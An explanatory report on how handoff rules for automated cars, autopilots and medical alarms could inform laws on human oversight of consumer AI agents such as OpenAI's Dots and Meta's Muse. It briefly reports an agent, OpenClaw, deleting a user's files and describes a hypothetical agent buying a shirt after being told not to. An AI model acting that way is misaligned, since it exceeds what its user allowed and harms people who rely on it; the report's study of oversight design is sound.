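# Machine-to-human handoff rules in cars, aircraft and medical devices as models for AI agent oversight law

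## What is a handoff rule, and why consider one for AI agents?

A handoff rule is a legal or technical requirement for how a machine passes control, or a decision, to a person. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets one for cars with automated lane keeping, which can steer, brake and accelerate on their own for long stretches of motorway. Before the driver's exit, the car must issue a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. When it does, any on-board screen the driver was using for something other than driving shuts off. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally ends in a standstill. A manufacturer must show that its cars follow this sequence before an authority will approve them.

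OpenAI launched its personal AI agents, called Dots, in September 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that the company opened them to ordinary paying subscribers on December 2. A Dot has its own computer, works in whatever apps its user connects and keeps working between conversations, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. In an example from the company's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot detects that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta's Muse, launched three weeks before Dots, sends email, books travel, fills in forms and buys things. It too keeps working after the user closes the app, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book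 Travel, and Shop*.

Both products stop at certain points and wait for a person, much as the car does before the exit, but OpenAI and Meta chose those points themselves. Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cyber crime give governments ways to steer developers towards agents that people can oversee. But a general duty of oversight does not set out what a machine must do, and in what order, when nobody answers. Mistakes have already happened. Summer Yue of Meta reported that an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from a Mac after Yue had given it access to email, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

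### Handoffs and agents

"Handoff" can mean passing a person control or passing them a decision, and these make different demands on them. The driver at the motorway exit has to take over a car already moving at speed, while the owner of the television only has to answer a question, and the Dot will do the rest of the work whatever the answer.

AI agents hand control to the user in some cases and ask for permission in others. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, had a "takeover mode" in which the user took over the browser to type in passwords and payment details. OpenAI wrote that Operator did not collect or screenshot what the user entered. Before submitting an order or sending an email, Operator kept control and asked the user a yes-or-no question, which is usually called an approval request.

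An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on outside systems. In an example from Fortune (2026), a chatbot suggests a shirt and waits, while an agent can use the customer's account, contact other services and complete the purchase. Some definitions are broader. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA-led paper on new kinds of aircraft by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, counts any non-organic system that runs on a computational algorithm as a "machine agent", which would include an ordinary autopilot. For a law about software that spends money and sends messages, the ability to act on outside systems is the part of the definition that matters, and an agent can have more or less of it. According to PPC Land, a Muse user can let the agent read email without letting it send any. An agent that can only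 read email may misread a message, but one that can also send email may commit its user to something.

### Approving, watching and answering

People oversee machines in three main arrangements, and a single product may use all of them.

A person can be required to approve each action before the machine takes it. Purchases by Dots AI agents worked this way when they launched in November 2026. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) explains that the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves with a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan, before the purchase goes through. But Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start to approve by reflex, so that the approvals no longer protect anyone.

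A person may instead watch the machine work and intervene on seeing something wrong, as pilots do with an autopilot engaged. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product, had a "watch mode" that, in OpenAI's description, required the user to supervise it on certain sites. The person has to notice problems unprompted, and people in aviation have long disagreed about how well humans do this. Neogi and colleagues point out that the report most often cited against human monitors, by the psychologist Paul Fitts, found people to be poor *passive* monitors, so better-designed displays and tasks might improve their performance. Requiring users to watch a consumer agent removes much of its appeal, which is that they don't have to watch it. When ChatGPT agent came out, its makers told reporters that a job might take 15 to 30 minutes and that users could leave it running in the background, according to Tech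 Wire Asia (2025).

Finally, a person may be on call. The machine works alone while the person does something else, and it calls them in defined circumstances. Automated lane keeping is the clearest example. Muse also works partly this way, since it monitors progress on a long task and returns to the user when something changes or a step needs approval. On-call oversight requires the least attention from the person but depends most on the handoff. The machine has to recognise when to call, the call has to reach the person, and the person has to understand a situation that developed without them.

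Real products mix these arrangements action by action. In Muse, a separate system called Sentinel examines each action the agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. The mix also changes over a product's life. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, with spending limits, categories and time periods agreed beforehand. That would move shopping from approval towards on-call oversight without any change in the law. A statute that required "human oversight" without naming the arrangement would probably permit either.

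### Eight elements

Handoff rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices use different terms, but a complete rule in any of these fields has to settle the same eight questions.

1. Trigger: the event or condition that starts the handoff. Regulation 157 separates planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry.
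2. Signal: the means by which the machine tells the person that a handoff has begun. An infusion pump that detects a blocked line sounds an alarm and shows the cause on its screen.
3. Time allowance: the time that the rule gives, or assumes, for a person to notice, understand and act. For an automated car it is normally at least ten seconds.
4. Readiness check: a test of whether the person is present and able to take over. In watch mode, ChatGPT agent checked whether the user still had a sensitive page, such as a bank account, open in front of them.
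5. Default action: what the machine does if nobody takes over. The car comes to a standstill; ChatGPT agent stopped working when its user switched to another tab.
6. Confirmation: evidence that control, or the decision, has in fact passed to the right person. The face or fingerprint scan for a Dot's purchase does this job, since a stray tap on the screen is not enough.
7. Record: stored data from which others can later reconstruct the handoff. Regulation 157 provides for a data storage system in the car that makes it possible to establish how the driver and the automation interacted.
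8. Allocation of responsibility: who answers for the outcome before, during and after the handoff. A pilot may, for instance, be responsible for a landing while an automatic hover mode decides how fast the aircraft slows down.

The hover mode comes from Neogi and colleagues, who describe it as an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one party has the authority to act and another answers for the result. The responsible party then has to monitor the one that acts, an extra job that the automation created. A user whose agent shops under a standing permission is in much the same position.

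The elements also depend on each other. A generous time allowance helps little if the signal goes to a phone in another room, and a readiness check achieves nothing unless the rule sets a default action for a failed check. Record and responsibility are even more closely linked, as the rest of Fortune's shirt story shows. A customer tells an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, the agent orders one anyway, and the customer disputes the charge. The retailer can show that the order came through the customer's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All of these records may be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the task the customer set. In a car, one recorder can capture both sides of the handoff, but an agent's actions run across several companies, each of which can verify only its own part.

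### Regulation, guidance and standards

Handoff rules also differ in legal force. If a rule is a binding regulation, a product that fails to meet it cannot get approval or go on sale. Regulation 157 is of this type. It applies in every country that belongs to the underlying 1958 agreement on vehicle rules and did not object to the regulation. The treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. Binding regulations can still change. The same record shows amendments in every year from 2021 to 2026, and the top speed for automated lane keeping rose from 60 km/h in the original text to 130 km/h by the 2023 version.

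A regulator's official compliance guidance describes a way of meeting a regulation that the regulator will accept. The standard example is the advisory circulars of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer may take another route but must persuade the FAA that the result is just as good, so in practice many firms treat guidance as binding.

Industry or professional committees write voluntary technical standards, which are not binding on their own. They gain force when a regulator accepts them as evidence of compliance or a customer writes them into a contract. For example, two standards from the engineering body SAE, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, describe how to develop an aircraft system and assess its safety. Authorities recognise the practices in them as a means of complying with the US regulation on equipment failure.

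The three fields combine these instruments differently. For cars, the regulation contains the sequence and the numbers. In aviation, the binding text is short and general, and guidance and standards contain much of the detail. Neogi and colleagues note that one US rule for large aeroplanes requires equipment to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" and to let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". Medical alarms rely most on standards, chiefly the international standard IEC 60601-1-8, which the US Food and Drug Administration recognises. A "rule" may therefore be a legal command in one field and a committee's recommendation that nearly everyone follows in another. Anyone who copies a number from one field into a law on agents should check which it was.

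### Reasons to borrow and reasons for caution

The argument for borrowing from other fields is that their engineers and regulators have spent decades testing handoffs between machines and people, investigating accidents and revising the rules. They have also set numerical thresholds. Regulation 157 defines "imminent collision risk" as the risk of a collision that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid, rather than leaving the term to the manufacturer's judgement. The corresponding terms for AI agents are much looser. Operator was to seek approval before any "significant" action, ChatGPT agent before "high-impact" ones and Muse before "sensitive" ones, and engineers could reasonably interpret each of these terms quite differently.

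However, the existing rules cover narrow tasks and particular people. Automated lane keeping operates only with a driver in the seat, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The airworthiness rules were written on the assumption that a pilot uses the aircraft as a tool and is responsible for flying it safely. Even trained crews do not always react to a failure as designers expected, and after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents the authorities asked two SAE committees to address that problem. Agents have no such limits on tasks or users. CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* that OpenAI presented Dots as help with everything from travel and household budgets to debugging computer systems. The person who receives an agent's approval request needs no licence, may well be asleep, and may know nothing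 about the system the agent is about to change.

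## How must an automated car hand control back to its driver?

United Nations Regulation 157, which first took effect on 22 January 2021, sets out the handoff as a timed sequence. The figures below come from the March 2023 version, so a carmaker seeking approval today would have to check them against later amendments. The regulation leaves the driver's duties, and any immunity from prosecution while the system drives, to national law.

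While automated lane keeping is active, the system performs the whole driving task. The United Nations text requires it to manage every situation, including its own failures, even after it has demanded that the driver take over. A car that issued this demand and then simply stopped steering would not be approved.

### What starts a transition demand

Before a car is approved, its manufacturer must declare the types of situation in which the car will demand that the driver take over. How early the car must issue the demand depends on how much warning it has of the situation.

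For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the takeover demand early enough that, if the driver never responds, it can complete a minimum risk manoeuvre and stop before the exit. For an unplanned event, or any failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

Drivers can trigger a takeover demand, sometimes unintentionally, by unbuckling the seat belt, leaving the seat for more than a second, switching on the indicator or pressing a pedal beyond a certain threshold. The car must also demand a takeover when any of the conditions for switching the system on is no longer met. Those conditions cover the weather, the type of road and the data recorder, so a car whose recorder has failed must hand back control even if it can still drive well.

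### Ten seconds of waiting

Once the demand begins, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless something forces it to, such as a queue of traffic ahead, or a warning jolt that starts below 20 km/h brings it to a halt. The system must also control the wipers, lights and demister so that the returning driver can see out.

The demand to take over starts with a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. The display must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel. The shutdown of on-board screens does not affect a phone or book the driver is holding. Within four seconds, the car must escalate the warnings and keep them at the higher level until the demand ends. The escalated warnings must include a constant or pulsing physical warning unless the car is standing still. The regulation lets the manufacturer decide how to design the escalation.

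If the driver still has not responded, the car begins the minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the start of the demand. This minimum wait is a requirement on the manufacturer rather than a deadline for the driver, who can validly take over after three seconds, after twelve, or when the car is already braking to a halt. The regulation does not set a maximum wait. For a planned event, the distance to the exit limits how long the car can wait. For an unplanned event, the car may wait longer than ten seconds as long as it can go on driving safely. Researchers have used takeover experiments to study whether ten seconds is enough for someone who was absorbed in a film.

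In a severe failure, the ten-second minimum does not apply and the car may start the manoeuvre at once. The definitions keep this exception narrow. A severe failure of the lane-keeping system is a very improbable one that affects safe operation, such as the loss of an electronic control unit. The failure of a single sensor does not count unless something else makes it dangerous. A severe vehicle failure is one that would also affect a human driver, such as a loss of power, faulty brakes or a sudden drop in tyre pressure. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures will trigger an immediate manoeuvre, so it cannot decide after a crash that an emergency excused the car from waiting.

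### If nobody takes over

During the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²). It may brake harder for very short periods to get the driver's attention, or in a severe failure. The warnings also change. For example, the steering-wheel symbol might flash red. The driver can still take control until the car stops.

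The regulation requires the car to choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most in the circumstances. The options range from a hard shoulder to the slowest lane of traffic or, at worst, the lane it is already in. Because a stationary car in a fast lane is itself a hazard, the UN permits speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre. Such a car must normally wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins before it starts to change lanes. During the lane change, it must use its indicators instead of its hazard lights, which shows other drivers where it is going.

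Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver cannot reactivate automated lane keeping until the next time the engine starts, and the system cannot resume driving on its own even if conditions improve. This makes ignoring a demand inconvenient and probably discourages drivers from letting the car stop itself so that they can carry on with another activity.

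### Checking that the driver is available

A demand is of little use if the driver is asleep, so the car has to check throughout the journey that the driver is available. It monitors whether the driver is in the seat, belted and able to take over.

Under the regulation, the car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate indicators have each shown availability within the previous 30 seconds. Indicators can include blinking, deliberate head or body movements, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. Manufacturers choose the combination but must justify it with documented evidence. When the car classifies the driver as unavailable, or can no longer monitor two indicators, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car issues a transition demand.

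Suppose a driver loses consciousness at 130 km/h without slumping out of position. If the car used the full 30 seconds, then the full 15 seconds of warning, and then waited the minimum ten seconds, it would travel almost 2 km before beginning the manoeuvre. It would stop a little over a minute after the driver passed out, about 2.1 km down the road. A better system could react much sooner, since the regulation allows it to judge the driver unavailable at any time. But with delays this long allowed, the readiness check depends heavily on the car's ability to drive itself in the meantime.

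### When the car may let go

The regulation is just as strict about when the car gives up control. A driver can switch the system off with a dedicated control, but that control must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and the car must make sure that the driver is in charge of the steering at the time. A driver who is holding the wheel can also end the automation by braking, accelerating or steering firmly enough. If the driver brakes with no hands on the wheel, the car responds to the brake and issues a transition demand, but it continues to steer.

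During a demand to take over, the driver can also simply take hold of the wheel. The system may then switch off only if it confirms that the driver is attentive. It is enough that the driver is looking mainly at the road, is looking at the mirrors or has turned their head towards the task of driving. The test establishes that the driver has their hands on the wheel and is looking in roughly the right direction, but not that they know why the system issued the demand. That knowledge may matter more when the reason is a hazard such as a load of timber in the next lane.

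The regulation gives the driver priority over the machine in nearly all circumstances, with a few specified exceptions. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay switching off until the danger of a collision has passed. It may also weaken or suppress a driver's input that would itself cause an imminent collision.

After the handoff, the car may not automatically switch to a lesser form of assistance that continues to steer or hold a speed. Otherwise, a driver who has taken over might feel the wheel moving and assume that the car is still in charge. The car may still provide brief steering support that fades out as the driver gets used to the wheel again, and emergency braking and stability control stay on. In December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed that the newer rules for automated vehicles permit fallback to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory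 Project*, an online index of UN vehicle-rule documents.

### A worked example at 130 km/h

The regulation gives the driver a lot of time for some events and none for others because of how far a car travels at speed. At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 metres every second, or 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at a steady 4 m/s², it then needs another 163 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration) and about nine seconds to stop.

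| Time since the demand began | Distance travelled | What happens if the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Visual signal with sound or vibration; the car's entertainment screens shut off |
| 4 s | 144 m | Latest point for escalation |
| 10 s | 361 m | Earliest start of the minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 19 s | 524 m | Standstill |

If the car holds its speed while it waits for the driver, it must therefore issue its demand about 524 metres before a planned exit. Gentler braking or a longer wait would increase that distance, and slowing down during the wait would reduce it.

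The car's sensors do not have to reach nearly that far. For a top speed of 130 km/h, the regulation requires a forward detection range of at least 150 metres, which the car covers in about four seconds. The required range was also too short when the limit was 60 km/h, at 46 metres for a full sequence that takes about 200 metres at that speed. So a car can announce an exit in good time only because it has the route in advance. It may not detect a stopped lorry until the driver has no time left to respond, which would make the ten-second wait useless.

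The regulation requires the car to handle sudden hazards itself. The required detection range is based on braking at 5 m/s², which would stop the car in 130 metres and leave about half a second for the system to react. The car must be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any operating speed. If a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary and may swerve if that is at least as safe.

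For another vehicle that cuts in, the United Nations text even gives a formula. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact exceeds

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. The fraction represents braking at 6 m/s², and the extra 0.35 seconds allows for a delay. The formula applies when the slower vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If it is travelling 36 km/h (10 m/s) slower than the automated car, the threshold works out at about 1.2 seconds. Nobody could hand over a car in that time.

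The regulation concedes that the car may not avoid every collision outside the conditions it describes, but it forbids the system to deactivate in those other conditions. Without this rule, the system could hand over a second before impact and leave the crash to the driver. The ten-second wait for the driver would also lose much of its value without it, since the system could stop driving when the task became difficult.

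The ten-second figure has no obvious equivalent for AI agents, because it applies to a driver already sitting at the controls. Counting back from a known event is easier to apply to agents. An agent that has to renew a contract by Friday could count back from that deadline to decide when to ask its user, assuming that the user will not reply.

### What the recorder stores

The car's data recorder must log when the system switches on and off, when a transition demand begins, when a minimum risk manoeuvre or an emergency manoeuvre starts, and when the car suppresses a driver's input. It must also log collisions and severe failures.

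For each of these it stores the date, the time to the second (accurate to within one second) and, where relevant, the reason. The possible reasons for a transition demand include a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an absent or unbuckled driver, a system failure and several kinds of driver input. An investigator could establish, for example, that a demand began at 14:02:10 because of an unplanned event and that the driver took over by steering at 14:02:17. The record must also make it possible to identify the software version that was running, which matters because an update can change the car's behaviour overnight.

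The data must survive a crash of a defined severity and remain readable through a standard port without the car's main power supply. Manufacturers must protect it against tampering. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. According to a note in the regulation, the UN's experts were considering a capacity of 2,500 entries, or roughly six months of use. National law governs access to the data.

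The required log shows who had control and when, but not whether the driver understood the situation. It need not include video or show where the driver was looking when the car gave up control. The required list of reasons for switching off covers the driver using the dedicated control, steering, braking or accelerating. It has no separate code for a driver who takes hold of the wheel in response to a takeover demand, although the regulation accepts that as a valid takeover. Manufacturers can record more, but investigators cannot rely on their doing so.

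### Assisted driving: Regulation 171

Many cars on sale can steer and hold their speed for long periods without legally taking over the driving task. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect on 22 September 2024, covers these driver control assistance systems. (UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum that writes the UN's vehicle rules.) Under the regulation, the driver stays responsible throughout, so there is no handoff of responsibility to regulate. This is true even though such a car might look to a passenger much like one with automated lane keeping.

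An assisted car still has to monitor whether the driver has hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both, and warn a driver who seems disengaged. If the driver ignores the warnings and does not take the necessary control, the car brings itself to a complete stop. The sequence resembles the one in Regulation 157, but a warning in an automated car is a request to resume a task that the car has been performing legitimately, while the driver of an assisted car was responsible for that task all along.

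This arrangement depends on sustained human attention, a weakness acknowledged in the regulation. According to UNECE, the better the system works, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less. UNECE adds that current monitoring can detect only physical signs of disengagement, so it can miss a driver who looks straight ahead while thinking about something else. The regulation also requires manufacturers to provide educational material but, according to its text, cannot guarantee that drivers will read or understand it.

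The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety campaign group, objects to the rules for hands-off assistance. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door*, it argues that more capable assistance turns drivers into passive supervisors while they remain fully responsible in law for whatever the car does. UNECE accepts this premise in its own text, but the two disagree over whether warnings and a final stop are enough to compensate.

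Regulation 171 also grades its requirements by wording. It uses "shall" for what a car can always do, "shall aim to" for what circumstances might sometimes prevent, and "shall be designed to" for results that would be difficult to test, where the authority examines the design instead. Regulation 157 uses "shall aim" in places, such as for the 4 m/s² limit, but explains the distinction less clearly. Similar grading could be useful in a law on AI agents, since nobody could test every case of a duty to recognise when the agent needs a person.

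### The rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method. The two sets have largely the same technical content but take different legal routes.

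Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. According to a notice in the Federal Register, each party is expected to begin incorporating some or all of the regulation into its own law. It does not apply directly to manufacturers. Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, like Regulation 157, so once it is in force, an approval in one country would count in others. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft and gave them six months to object. The regulation will become binding at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. If there are still 57 parties, blocking it would take twelve objections.

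Both sets of rules distinguish between features that rely on a fallback user, the person expected to take over when the system requests it, and features that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an overview by a vehicle security company, a car that relies on a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for the state in which it waits after abandoning the journey.

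These are the same elements as in Regulation 157, but probably without the ten-second minimum. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the user-safety provisions, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. One would have the car abandon the handoff and fall back to a mitigated risk condition if the user was not "suitably engaged" when "the time available for transition" ran out. The proposal gives no number of seconds, and its wording fits an allowance that varies with the situation better than a fixed minimum.

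The same proposals suggest that the 2026 text leaves much of the sequence open. One would require the car to escalate its warnings if the user was not re-engaging as expected. Another would suspend entertainment at the start of the handoff. Regulation 157 explicitly includes both features. A further proposal deals with advance notice to the user because, according to the summary, the existing text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handoff begins. A time allowance cannot work without an agreed starting point.

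Some of the proposed changes would go further than Regulation 157. The car would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. The user would count as suitably engaged only if they were physically able to operate the controls and had responded appropriately to the handoff. This requirement would come closer to testing whether the person is actually driving. None of these proposals was in the rules as of October.

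The annexes still contain some numbers. A May 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) set a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on fallback to a mitigated risk condition. It also specified that the recorder should keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. These images would supply some of the information missing from the older log, though they might not show the driver.

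### Fixed numbers or a safety case

The bigger change is in how a manufacturer proves that its car is safe. Under the 2026 rules it must submit a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a structured argument, made up of claims, reasoning and evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Authorities also audit the company's safety management, and the company must report serious events once its vehicles are on the road. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told a UN meeting in March that the rules rely on these tools more than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

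Regulation 157 can set a ten-second minimum because it covers one task on one type of road, with a driver always in the seat. The new rules have to cover cars, buses and lorries in any conditions for which a manufacturer designs them, including vehicles with nobody to hand over to, so a single time allowance would be too short for some and pointless for others. A fixed number can also become a target. A manufacturer whose drivers needed 14 seconds on average could still meet a ten-second minimum, but in a safety case it would, at least in principle, have to address the problem.

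The main objection is that the rules do not make clear what counts as a pass. They require a car to match the performance of a "competent and careful human driver", but do not define that baseline or explain how a company would show that its car had met it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained to the country's road safety regulator that the standard has no objective measurement criteria. It also objected that, without a threshold for "sufficient" validation, the obligation to test has no clear end. American manufacturers want precise rules because they certify their own vehicles, and they can do so only against standards that they can measure. The Alliance still supported adoption of the global regulation, but criticised its detailed requirements on simulation as too prescriptive.

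Later guidance has not settled the matter. A draft European Commission text on testing the fallback response, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the overall number. In revising it, the drafters removed references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This omission matters for handoffs because a test with a handful of the company's own engineers would be weak evidence of how the public will respond. Without a minimum sample, a regulator has to argue case by case that a test used too few people.

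GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* confirms that the performance requirements specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. The drafters expect a full stop with the parking brake on, and perhaps hazard lights. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom has also identified requirements in Regulation 185 that lack specific assessment provisions.

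National governments can restore some of the detail that the global draft leaves out. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's representative told the UN working party in January that its national regulation would build on the draft with additional and more detailed provisions. If other countries do the same, manufacturers could face different numerical requirements in each market under a flexible international rule, which is roughly what the UN was trying to avoid.

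The two approaches differ in degree. Regulation 157 already requires a good deal of argument and evidence. The manufacturer has to justify its availability indicators, its thresholds for driver input and its strategy for severe failures, and an authority assesses the reasoning. The regulation even uses the competent and careful driver as the standard for hazards that the numerical tests do not cover. Its numerical limits mostly govern the car's behaviour towards the driver: how soon the warnings escalate, how long the car waits, and how recently the driver must have shown signs of being available.

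It seems sensible to set a fixed minimum time for the driver to take over and to leave sensors and software to a safety case. Sensors and software differ between manufacturers and improve every year, while human reaction times stay much the same. A fixed minimum also helps a driver who rents an unfamiliar car, because it will allow at least as much time as the last one did, and the authority can check it with a simple timing test. The minimum works best alongside a duty to show that it is long enough. Regulation 157 includes such a duty. In addition to the ten seconds, it requires the demand to take over to begin early enough for a safe transition to manual driving.

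## What must happen when an autopilot disconnects?

An airliner's autopilot may disconnect immediately, as long as a warning follows, whereas an automated car must keep driving for at least ten seconds while it waits for its driver. The US rule for autopilots, section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1329), applies to transport category aeroplanes, which include airliners and many business jets. It covers the whole flight guidance system: the autopilot, which moves the flight controls; the autothrust, which sets engine power; and the flight director, which displays steering cues for a pilot flying by hand. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has an almost identical rule because US and European authorities developed the two together.

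The rule is short, and most of the detail is in Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016). The figures below come from that edition and may not all be current, because the edition now in force includes a second set of changes, according to the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014).

### The accidents behind the 2006 rule

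The rule took its present form in 2006. The previous US version did not require a warning when the autopilot disconnected, although the European version did, and American manufacturers fitted warnings anyway to comply with a more general requirement. The FAA's proposal for the new rule, *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), traced the revision to a study of cockpit automation that followed a crash at Nagoya, Japan.

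On 26 April 1994, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 tried to correct the autopilot while it was still engaged. Their inputs opposed the autopilot's until the aircraft was badly out of trim, meaning it would not hold its attitude without heavy force on the controls. With high thrust and the flaps retracted too far, it stalled, and 264 people died. In July 1996, the captain of an American Airlines MD-11 descending on autopilot began to doubt that it would level off at 24,000 feet, pulled back on the control column and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft pitched violently, at 2.3 times the force of gravity, injuring four people.

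An autopilot can also fail too gently for the crew to notice. In 1991 US investigators began examining an incident in which a cruising airliner rolled into a steep bank, lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached supersonic speed before its pilots recovered. They found that a failed autopilot could roll an aircraft so slowly that the crew would barely feel it, according to the FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy statement first proposed in 1999. *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), the final rule published in the Federal Register, attributes the resulting safety recommendation to the Nagoya crash. But the recommendation's number, A-92-035, dates from 1992, and its wording matches the slow-roll incident.

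The study team, which reported in 1996, included specialists from NASA, the European authorities and three American universities. Pilots told the team that they often asked "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" For every aircraft type it studied, the team heard concerns about whether pilots knew which mode the autopilot was in.

The FAA calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it averted seven accidents in 34 years, but admitted that the changes might not have prevented the earlier accidents. The rule applies to new designs and some major modifications, so older types can keep flying under earlier versions of the rule.

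### Switching off and overpowering the autopilot

The federal rule *Flight guidance system*, published in the eCFR, requires a quick disengagement control on each pilot's control wheel or its equivalent, such as a sidestick. The FAA's circular adds that pilots should be able to find the control without looking and operate it without shifting their grip. Manufacturers must assess what would happen if the control failed. If a manufacturer argues that the crew could land safely with the autopilot still engaged, it should demonstrate this in flight. The FAA does not accept pulling a circuit breaker as a backup.

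A car must check that the driver is in control of the steering before it responds to the off switch, but Section 25.1329 does not require an autopilot to make a similar check of the pilot. The section prioritizes fast disconnection, and the circular addresses accidental presses through the position and design of the button.

Designers once assumed that pilots would always press this button before moving the controls. The accidents showed that some pilots instead pull or push against an engaged autopilot. If the autopilot stays engaged, the two tail surfaces that control pitch can oppose each other, and the aircraft may pitch sharply when the pilot lets go or the autopilot disconnects. The rule therefore prohibits an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew overrides it by force.

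According to the circular, the autopilot should disengage when a pilot applies significant force to the control column or wheel. On some aircraft types the threshold is 25 pounds, and it is higher for some approaches and landings. The autopilot should not disengage if a pilot bumps the column while getting into the seat. A lighter push held for a long time must also be safe, and so must any design in which the autopilot stays engaged despite the force.

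One member of the working group objected to a draft that called an override a "normal condition", fearing that people would see it as a normal way to switch off the autopilot. The FAA changed the phrase to "normal event" and said that an override is not the preferred method. But it refused to class overrides as abnormal, because the rule would then permit a larger jolt in a situation that had caused several accidents. It also declined to prohibit them, since force might be a crew's last resort. The FAA's position seems right, because people under pressure do not always use the approved control. Similarly, the user of an AI agent might start correcting a document by hand while the agent is still editing it.

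### How large a jolt the rule allows

When an autopilot disengages, the aircraft may lurch, particularly if the autopilot was compensating for an imbalance. The rule's term for this disturbance is a transient. In normal conditions, including moderate turbulence and most icing, disengagement may cause no more than a minor transient, meaning slightly more work for the crew or some discomfort for passengers. In severe weather, or after a failure such as the loss of an engine, the rule allows a significant transient. This may include non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

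Canada's aviation authority objected to the reference to injuries because it thought people would interpret it differently, and wanted to leave the decision to certification specialists. The FAA kept the reference because the wording matches the categories it uses to grade equipment failures. The agency had already conceded in the proposal that the same acceleration might count as significant in a small commuter aircraft but not in a jumbo jet. The limit is imprecise, but it describes what an ordinary pilot must be able to handle, which is what matters in a handoff.

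### The disconnect warning

After the autopilot disengages, each pilot must receive a visual and auditory warning that is "timely and distinct from all other cockpit warnings". The FAA deliberately did not define "timely" in seconds. The requirement applies whether a pilot or the system disconnected the autopilot, because in both cases a pilot must immediately start flying by hand.

The autopilot disconnect sound should last long enough for both pilots to hear and recognise it, but not so long that it interferes with their conversation. Neither the FAA nor EASA sets a duration in seconds. The sound should continue until a pilot presses the quick disengagement control, re-engages the autopilot or silences it by another acceptable means.

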